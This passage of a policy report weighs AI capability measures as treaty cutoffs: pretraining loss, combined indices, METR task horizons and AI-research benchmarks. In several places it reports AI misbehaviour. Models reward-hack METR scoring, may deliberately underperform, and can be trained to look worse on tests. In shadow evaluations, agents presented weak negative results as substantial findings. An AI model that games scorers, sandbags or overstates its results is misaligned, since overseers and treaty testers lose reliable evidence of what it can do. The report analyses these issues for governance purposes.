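Capabilities can also accelerate while loss barely changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but two capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, which might explain the gap. This hypothesis comes from a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

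### What a loss limit leaves out

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve, going back to Claude 1. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. The table compares the OpenAI losses and Anthropic index scores in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, with Epoch AI's scores for the same models. OpenAI trained the reasoning models o1 and o3 with much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

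| Model | Pretraining loss (nats per token) | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index, with its margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118 to 131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140 to 144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144 to 149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131 to 139) |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Loss still mattered somewhat, since GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o, the other model without heavy reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

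The second drawback is that a developer can change the loss by rearranging training or altering the format of the test. For example, it could save its most useful data for a later stage, which would make the base model look worse but leave the finished model much the same. Larsen and colleagues describe a cruder trick, in which a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss is then infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that, but if a company trained its model to predict several tokens at once, they might struggle to tell whether the company was cheating or had found a better method.

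The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous and can strengthen behaviour that only fools the grader. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Kaplan's concern that companies would spend the delay finding better ways to train, which is an overhang problem that compute limits share.

How much a loss limit would slow progress depends on how much post-training can improve models without better base models. The most direct estimate comes from Ivanov's analysis of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained at the open-model frontier.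 Allowing for statistical error, the share could be from 35% to 75%.

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which it might not. Under a cap, companies would put more money and talent into post-training, so it could advance faster than it did in these data. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the cap.

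There is also reason to expect progress from post-training to slow. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that pretraining lets the model learn from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning on tasks that a machine can check, a model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single bit of information. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore takes a lot of compute. But it has already produced large gains, as GPT-4o and o3 show, so a state that relied on a loss limit alone would be taking a considerable risk.

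Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think auditors would probably notice the worst manipulation and companies could add limits on post-training later. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing power or delays before companies use new models. They disagree largely about whether a weak first standard makes a better one more likely. It may well do so between companies, but two hostile states could find a weak limit hard to amend if one had learned to exploit it.

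### Combining many tests into one score

Kaplan proposes using several measures together: overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. For overall capability, Anthropic uses an index adapted from Epoch AI's, which applies the method that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress. A computer program chooses the capability and difficulty scores that best fit all the known results to an S-shaped curve:

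expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The number s is larger for benchmarks that separate weak models from strong ones more sharply. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, explains that testers can estimate a model's score from any subset of benchmarks. Rivals could therefore drop a test that had leaked and add a new one without starting again, as long as enough models had taken both the old and new tests.

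A limit on a combined capability score would include the gains from post-training that a limit on pretraining loss misses. It would also apply to all developers at the same level of capability, however much compute each had used. But testers need a finished model and careful elicitation to get a score.

An index would regularly need new tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. Small score differences near the top of any test also have an exaggerated effect on the index. If s is 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 index points, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds about 7. A few faulty questions could therefore decide whether a model exceeded the limit.

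A combined score also has a margin of error. In Epoch AI's table from December 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3, with a range of 148 to 152.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, with a range of 146.6 to 152.6. A cutoff of 150 would have separated the two models even though their scores were too close to rank them reliably.

The choice of benchmarks can decide which country crosses a cutoff. Suppose country X's model scores 150 on coding tests and 140 on science tests, while country Y's scores 142 and 150. If coding tests have three quarters of the weight, X's model gets 147.5 overall and Y's gets 144. If science tests have three quarters, X's gets 142.5 and Y's gets 148. With a cutoff of 145, only X's model is over it under the first weighting, and only Y's under the second. Actual indices do not take a simple average, but including more tests of one kind shifts the result in the same way. An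 average can also hide the ability that a rival fears most, since a model that is exceptionally good at cyberattacks may have modest scores elsewhere.

Anthropic's and Epoch AI's indices share much of their data on older models, which may explain why their scores in the table differ by little more than two points. According to *Epoch AI*, a page from the same reference site as the one on the index, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The page warns against comparing the scores directly because few results link the two sets of benchmarks. The agreement on models from 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the choice of tests hardly matters for newer ones. A foreign government also could not recalculate a score that came from Anthropic's private tests.

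### What would change between states

Companies can publish figures from their own tests and let others study the trend, but rival states would need test text that both trusted and that neither had shown to its laboratories. Tests are usually kept secret because developers might train on them to get a better result, whereas under a limit developers would want a worse one. A developer that knew the text could train its model to predict those passages badly while leaving its useful abilities intact.

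Each government could contribute half of the text, written after the models finished training, and keep its half sealed until the test. If the test ran on the developer's computers, the text would no longer be secret afterwards, so the two governments would need either a new set of texts each time or machines they both trusted. They could check that a new set was as difficult as the last by running the same published base model on both sets.

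Testers would also need access to the base model. Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary text, so testers could not reliably measure pretraining loss from the finished product. Leading companies seldom release their base models, and a rival that stole one could do its own post-training. Testers could measure the loss without taking a copy of the model, because they need only the probability it gives to each correct token. But they would have to check that the base model they tested was the developer's newest and not an older, weaker one.

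Checking for manipulation would be even more intrusive. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. The nearest precedent is Anthropic's plan to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But Anthropic has agreed to admit these evaluators, and they do not work for a foreign government.

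When METR assessed Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions about risk even though the company withheld most of the supporting evidence. States could similarly have joint testers report only whether a model's loss was above or below the cutoff. This would hide the exact figure, which reveals how far ahead a laboratory is, but each government would have to trust testers whose evidence it could not fully examine.

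An index would be easier to administer in one respect, because testers can run a finished model without seeing its base version or training data. The two governments would still have to agree on the tests, and each would prefer those on which its own models looked weak. A model might also deliberately underperform. If the states could arrange access to either the base or the finished model, the main advantage of pretraining loss would be earlier warning.

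Pachocki's condition for passing a limit, better monitoring, would need the most rethinking. It would reassure people who fear that a developer will lose control of its model, but not a government that fears its rival will keep control of the model and use it as a weapon.

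## Using the length of tasks AI can complete

A defence minister would find it much easier to grasp that a rival's model can do a week of a skilled programmer's work than to interpret an index score of 150, because the index's scale is arbitrary. METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic, publishes the best-known measurements of this kind. It measures the task horizon, which it calls the "time horizon".

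### From tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure to express AI ability in human terms. In a post with the same title, METR explained that AI agents (models with tools that let them act over many steps) often have the skill for each step but struggle to string many together. Tasks that take people longer therefore tend to be harder for AI.

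METR begins by choosing tasks, most of them from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. The easiest, such as a question about the grammar of a programming language, take people a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one that takes a programmer about 30 hours: repairing the software that steers a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

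METR then pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs four hours and another needs nine, the task counts as six hours long. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

Next, the testers run the AI. They adjust its tools and prompts on a small practice set, then run it six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and tokens. Models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking, so people review suspicious runs and correct the scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

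Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates each model's success to the logarithm of human time:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The same curve gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

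Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026. The curve gives the model a 70% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. Two governments could therefore describe the same model differently, one as able to do more than a day's work and the other as reliable for little more than an hour.

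### What a 12-hour horizon means

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take a person, not how long the model works alone. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a contractor, rather than an engineer who already knows the code.

The long tasks METR has in mind are ones such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

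The 50% chance is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model again therefore helps with only some tasks.

The choice of 50% is a convention and has no special connection with danger. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that for some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate at all would be transformative. Spies who can attack a network a hundred times may also be satisfied with a model that succeeds occasionally. But a state that put a model in charge of its own power grid would want reliability far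 above 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result.

### Results from January to November 2026

METR revised its task set in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the new set had 228 tasks, up from 170, and the number that would take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the others.

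The new tasks changed the results for old models, even though the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. If a treaty had set its cutoff at three hours, switching to the new tasks would have put GPT-5 over the limit.

Growth also looked faster on the new tasks. Among models released since 2023, the longest horizon doubled every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones. Among those released since 2024, it doubled every 89 days, compared with 109. Over the whole period since 2019, it had doubled about every seven months.

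Claude Opus 4.6 was released soon afterwards with a horizon of about 12 hours, and in May METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A set with longer tasks was not available until November. At the recent pace, the best models' horizon would have more than tripled in those six months, and a government relying on METR's public figures could not have known how much it had grown.

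METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The exponential trend has therefore continued on tasks that a program can check.

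AI models did much less well when METR gave them tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

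Kinniment and colleagues add in their full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Matt Putz, one of them, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts can disagree about whether a research design is any good, whereas a programmer's test either passes or fails. Such disagreement is already a difficulty for a nonprofit, and it would be much worse for two governments with opposite interests in the answer.

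### Measurement error and a treaty cutoff

METR's 95% interval for the length of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 can complete runs from about 5 hours to 66. The upper end is 13 times the lower, a gap of 3.7 doublings. That is about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months, or 11 to 16 months at METR's January doubling times for recent models.

The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved many of the hardest tasks, leaving too few to show where its ability ended. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier, the upper end of the interval was only about four times the lower. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result for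 Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours.

Suppose a treaty requires notification when a model's task length reaches 24 hours. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 is half that, but the true figure might be well above 24 hours. To be safe, negotiators could apply the cutoff to the upper end of the interval. If intervals stayed this wide in proportion, notification would come about nine months before best estimates reached 24 hours. If negotiators applied the cutoff to the lower end to avoid false alarms, notification would come about four months after best estimates reached it. This choice could matter more than whether the cutoff is 24 or 48 hours, which are only one doubling apart.

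Two governments that used the same tasks would probably disagree by less than METR's interval, which shows how much the result might change with an entirely different set of tasks. When METR ran Opus 4.5 on one set of tasks with two different testing systems, it got 289 minutes and 270 minutes. Letting each side use its own tasks would therefore be a mistake. But if the shared tasks happen to suit or handicap a model, both governments will make the same error.

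### Five readings of the same model

Analysts have to make choices that change the result, even when the test runs are identical. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a quarter. A METR researcher then tried many other reasonable methods on the same data. The table shows how some of these methods affect the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

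| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| The same slope for every model | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Standard method, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

If the cutoff were eight hours, the first two methods would put the model over it and the other three would put it under. A competent statistician could defend either answer, so each side could argue for the one it preferred. METR correctly points out that all these results lie inside its published interval, but the interval is so wide that this is little help in enforcing a limit.

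The adjustment for human times is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the set probably appear so long partly because their lengths were overestimated, which makes strong models look stronger. The researcher could not rule out that correcting for these errors would lower the best models' horizons by as much as 60%, or change nothing.

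Under the standard method, a model's score can also fall when the model gets better at very short tasks. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the curve becomes flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task length. When the METR researcher replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A developer near a treaty limit could therefore lower its model's official score by making the model better at trivial tasks.

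Negotiators can remove this problem by fixing the slope in advance, since each extra success can then only raise the horizon. A common slope also gave the best predictions when METR tested each method on tasks it had held back. It would be a sensible choice for a treaty, even though it gives a lower figure for Opus 4.6.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong user found that the growth rate is much more stable than the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if human times were consistently off by as much as two people usually differ, every horizon would be multiplied or divided by 2.3. Counting the people who failed a task would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate might still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

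A treaty could use this stability by comparing models with each other. It might require notification when a new model's horizon reaches four times that of a named older model, with both tested on the same tasks by the same team. If the estimates of how long the tasks take humans were all 50% too high, the ratio would not change. In practice, the errors would cancel only partly, because they are larger for long tasks than for short ones.

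The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for them, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Difficulty therefore increased much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and five hours, though both are tenfold increases in length. Negotiators should not assume that a fourfold rise means the same thing at every point on the scale.

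### How well the horizon tracks danger

The abilities that states fear most involve long chains of steps. An agent that breaks into a power company's network has to explore the system, find a weakness, recover from failed attempts and remember what it has learned. METR's tasks include cybersecurity and machine learning, so the horizon measures something closer to those abilities than training compute or pretraining loss does. It also reflects the effects of reinforcement learning and better tools, which those two measures miss partly or completely.

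Most of METR's tasks involve software, where models have improved unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in both fields are easy to check automatically, so both suit reinforcement learning. METR replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This supports the exponential trend but doesn't justify any particular cutoff. States could not reliably infer from a 40-hour limit on software tasks how well the same model can plan a military campaign.

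Software work inside companies is also much messier than METR's tasks. METR accepts this and found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and worse still when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's models did worse on real work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks.

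*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for the same models on internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. By the OpenAI ratio, an eight-hour horizon on METR's kind of task corresponds to about 15 minutes of an OpenAI employee's work. The ratios are rough because Naam inferred the models' horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's capability index instead of using METR's own measurements. Employees may also have assigned some tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. Still, the gap is large enough that a treaty that used the term "task horizon" without listing the tasks would be almost meaningless.

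The choice of people whose times define task length matters just as much, and a state could legally exploit it. If the state insisted on timing better programmers who needed half as long as METR's contractors, a 24-hour task would become a 12-hour task and every model's measured horizon would halve. Under a limit stated in hours, the state's laboratories could then double their models' horizon once more before reaching the limit, which is about three and a half months of progress.

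Testing software also affects the results. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in METR's old testing system and 78 minutes in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164. Part of the difference is chance, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did perform better in the old system. To address this, METR first adjusts each model's tools on practice tasks. The developer will often know better than METR which tools suit its model, and under a treaty it would have a reason to withhold that information.

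The amount of compute used per attempt is harder to standardise. METR checks whether a model had enough tokens to finish, which guards against a limit that is obviously too low. But a state with a large data centre could give a model a hundred times as many tokens as METR does, or run many copies and keep the best result. The time horizon METR measures could then be well below what the state can achieve, and the difference would depend on the state's chips as much as on its model.

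Testers also can't measure a model's horizon until the model works, so the result comes late. METR publishes results only for public models, but a rival would worry most about unreleased ones. Officials could use the trend to forecast when the best models will cross a cutoff, but even specialists find this difficult. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week is between the two forecasts.

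Cotra wonders whether the idea of a horizon still makes sense for tasks that take several weeks. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a project of several months usually consists of smaller pieces that people can do in parallel. If AI managers can divide such a project and record progress well enough, agents with an 80-hour horizon might complete projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because planning the division may itself be a long task. A colleague has suggested instead measuring how long a large human team would need.

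If Cotra's more extreme case is right, a treaty cutoff of 1,000 hours gives hardly any more warning than one of 80 hours, because a state whose agents can complete 80-hour tasks can already use them to carry out 1,000-hour projects. A cutoff of a few working weeks would be safer, and testers could still measure it.

### A sample clause

The following clause would create a duty to notify but not prohibit anything. The 80-hour figure is only an example, and each term in italics needs a definition.

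> A party shall notify the other party within 30 days after a *model* under its *control* reaches a *50% task horizon* of 80 *hours*. *Joint testers* shall measure the horizon on the *agreed tasks*, using the *agreed human times*, *full elicitation* and an *agreed budget* for each *attempt*. They shall also decide what counts as a *success*. The model reaches the cutoff when the testers' *best estimate* of its horizon is at least 80 hours.

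| Term | What the parties could dispute | Possible definition |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether unreleased models, updated versions and teams of agents count | Any trained model in use, inside or outside the laboratory, including copies that work together on one task |
| Control | Who answers for a model that a company runs abroad | Any model trained on a party's territory or by a company based there |
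| 50% task horizon | Which curve to fit, and how much weight each task gets | A published formula with one slope, fixed in advance |
| Hours | Whether to count breaks, waiting time or the work of several people | Active working time of one person |
| Joint testers | Whether either government can block a result | Equal numbers from each side, with a chair both accept |
| Agreed tasks | Subjects, messiness, and who has seen them | Half from each side, kept secret until the test, with lengths from 20 to 320 hours |
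| Agreed human times | How skilled the people are, how well they know the project, and what to do when they fail | Three or more people from each country, new to the project, with a fixed rule for failures |
| Full elicitation | Which tools to use and whether testers may train the model further | The better result of the developer's own setup and the testers' |
| Agreed budget | Whether to count money, tokens or computing time | The cost of paying a person for the same task, at a fixed wage |
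| Attempt | Whether the model may try several times and submit its best answer | One submission, with any number of internal tries within the budget |
| Success | Whether a pass obtained by exploiting the scoring counts | An automatic check, then review by one person from each side |
| Best estimate | Whether to use the middle or one end of the interval | The middle of the interval from a computer program that both sides can run |

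Two governments could afford to build such a test. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Thirty such tasks, with six people on each, would cost about $1.4 million, far less than the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Time is a bigger difficulty, because a 320-hour task takes one person eight working weeks, and by the time the results are in, the best models' horizon may have grown by half.

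The budget rule needs care because computing gets cheaper. At $50 an hour, a model would get $4,000 to spend on an 80-hour task. If computing prices halve, it can do twice as much work for that money, so an old model might cross the cutoff without anyone changing it. That may be right, since the model has become more useful to the state that owns it. But a government that had declared the model in good faith the year before would need to know to test it again.

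The definition of "model" could matter most. If it leaves out teams of agents, a state could obey the clause while a thousand copies of a permitted model worked together on a project far longer than 80 hours. If it includes them, the testers have to run teams, and the result will depend heavily on how well someone has organised them.

A simpler clause would count completed tasks instead of using the curve. The parties could choose 20 secret tasks that each took people about 80 hours and require notification when a model completes ten of them. Officials without statistical training could check the count, and a model's failures on trivial tasks would no longer affect the result. The parties would learn less about models far above or below the threshold, and with only 20 tasks, luck would still matter. A model with an even chance on each task would complete seven or fewer about one time in eight.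 Testers might also need a margin for delays, which the parties should consider when they choose the cutoff. But two governments that distrust each other's statisticians could probably agree on a count of completed tasks more easily than on any other form of this measure.

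## Measuring how well AI does AI research

A model could reach an 80-hour task horizon on ordinary software work and still contribute little to developing its successor. States that worry mainly about AI improving AI would want to measure that ability directly. Researchers have built benchmarks for it, and since September 2026 Anthropic has also published figures on the share of its own research that AI does.

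### How automated research could widen a lead

Suppose country X is six months ahead of country Y in AI and both progress at the same pace. If AI systems then double X's pace but not Y's, X will be 18 months ahead after a year, measured at the old pace. If the better systems speed up research again, the gap will grow even faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research makes many years of progress in months. Y's government would then have very little time to decide whether to negotiate or attack.

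Sceptics reply that faster coding does little for the rest of research, such as judging results or waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, an AI that does it instantly can at most double the researcher's output. The steps that don't speed up set the limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude wrote code so quickly that human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

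In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several economic models to estimate how much this raised a researcher's total output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. The estimated gain from coding agents was more than twofold in every model, though research output does not necessarily grow in proportion to code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

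Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a company's overall progress, which comes from training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If the two contribute equally and AI speeds up only the algorithms, algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a figure between two and three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, which Cotra's simple model treats as equally important:

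algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up about four to nine times, the square of two to three. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, but this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelvefold.

If the model is roughly right, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the rate of progress, which partly supports the sceptics. But that doubling could still extend a six-month lead to 18 months within a year. The formula also suggests that chips would still matter after AI took over much of the labour. A state with the same AI researchers as its rival but a quarter of the experiment compute would make about half as much algorithmic progress.

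### What AI research benchmarks ask

Most AI research benchmarks give an agent a computer, a goal and a limited amount of time, then score the result automatically. The table describes five of them. The CORE-Bench results come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and the PostTrainBench results from Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026).

| Benchmark | Task | Score | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (2024) | Solve seven machine learning engineering problems | 0 for the starting code, 1 for an expert's solution | At release, agents scored four times as high as people when both had two hours; with 32 hours, people scored twice as high |
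| MLE-bench (2024) | Enter 75 past contests from Kaggle, a machine learning competition site | Share of contests in which the agent would have won a medal | About 17% for the best agent at release |
| PaperBench (2025) | Reproduce 20 research papers without the original code | Weighted share of a checklist of more than 8,000 items | 21% for the best agent at release; 41% for people with doctoral training, on three of the papers |
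| CORE-Bench (2024) | Rerun a published paper's code and data and get the same results | Share of results reproduced | About 20% in 2024, saturated fifteen months later |
| PostTrainBench (2026) | Improve four small base models through post-training | Average score of the improved models on seven tests | 23.2% for the best agent in March 2026; 51.1% for human teams |

RE-Bench is now mostly of historical interest. Its problems take people at least eight hours, while the best current models can finish tasks that take people a working week. MLE-bench and PaperBench come from the same period, so their early results are a poor guide to today's models. wunan, a LessWrong user, quoted a summary of one of the system cards Anthropic publishes with new models. According to that summary, all of the company's AI research tests were close to saturation.

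PostTrainBench left agents more room for improvement, but their scores were rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, barely above the base models' 7.5% without post-training, and GPT-5.2 reached 21.5% a few months later. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card did not mention this. A rival government would not have learned of it from benchmark results either.

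Harder replacements tend to need a lot of compute. The OpenRSI Index, an early project involving several universities, asks agents to improve on human methods for training models. One run of its pretraining task takes 18,432 H100-hours, or 48 days on sixteen H100s, the number of chips that Scher and colleagues would exempt from monitoring.

### How soon a fixed test expires

AI can quickly saturate even a very difficult benchmark. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. Benjamin Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, predicted 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September of that year, as Todd recounts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

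If two governments had trusted Todd's forecast, they might have set a 50% cutoff and expected it to last into 2027. Models would have passed it while officials were still arranging ratification. The treaty limiting nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, for example, entered into force sixteen years after it was signed.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain why AI models achieve high test scores before they produce the practical results those scores suggest. Designers often set a test's difficulty by what earlier models could do, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes also train their models for the test. A cutoff based on one public benchmark could therefore give a false alarm soon after the parties agreed to it, and once models had saturated the benchmark, it could not measure their further progress.

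### From well-specified tasks to open questions

Someone who sets a well-specified task has already chosen the question and decided what counts as success. The agent can try many changes and keep those that raise the score. A researcher with an open question has to find a promising idea, decide what evidence would test it and recognise when to give up.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, illustrates the difference. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Muon, a training method invented by humans, cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Agents have since beaten a human record at a version of this task by searching through many settings. But when Prime Intellect ran newer models without internet access, none of them found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind their best results all resembled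 published ones.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention more directly for Epoch AI. They asked agents to find a training technique that worked as well as one from a recent human paper the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human technique had raised a score from 50 to 60, the agents' techniques would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2.

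The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one. This kind of test needs a new discovery for each generation of models. It also covers only one technique, and another might have been easier or harder for the agents to match.

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call shadow evaluations. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

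The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the original authors. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it. A second test of one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced almost all the same failures.

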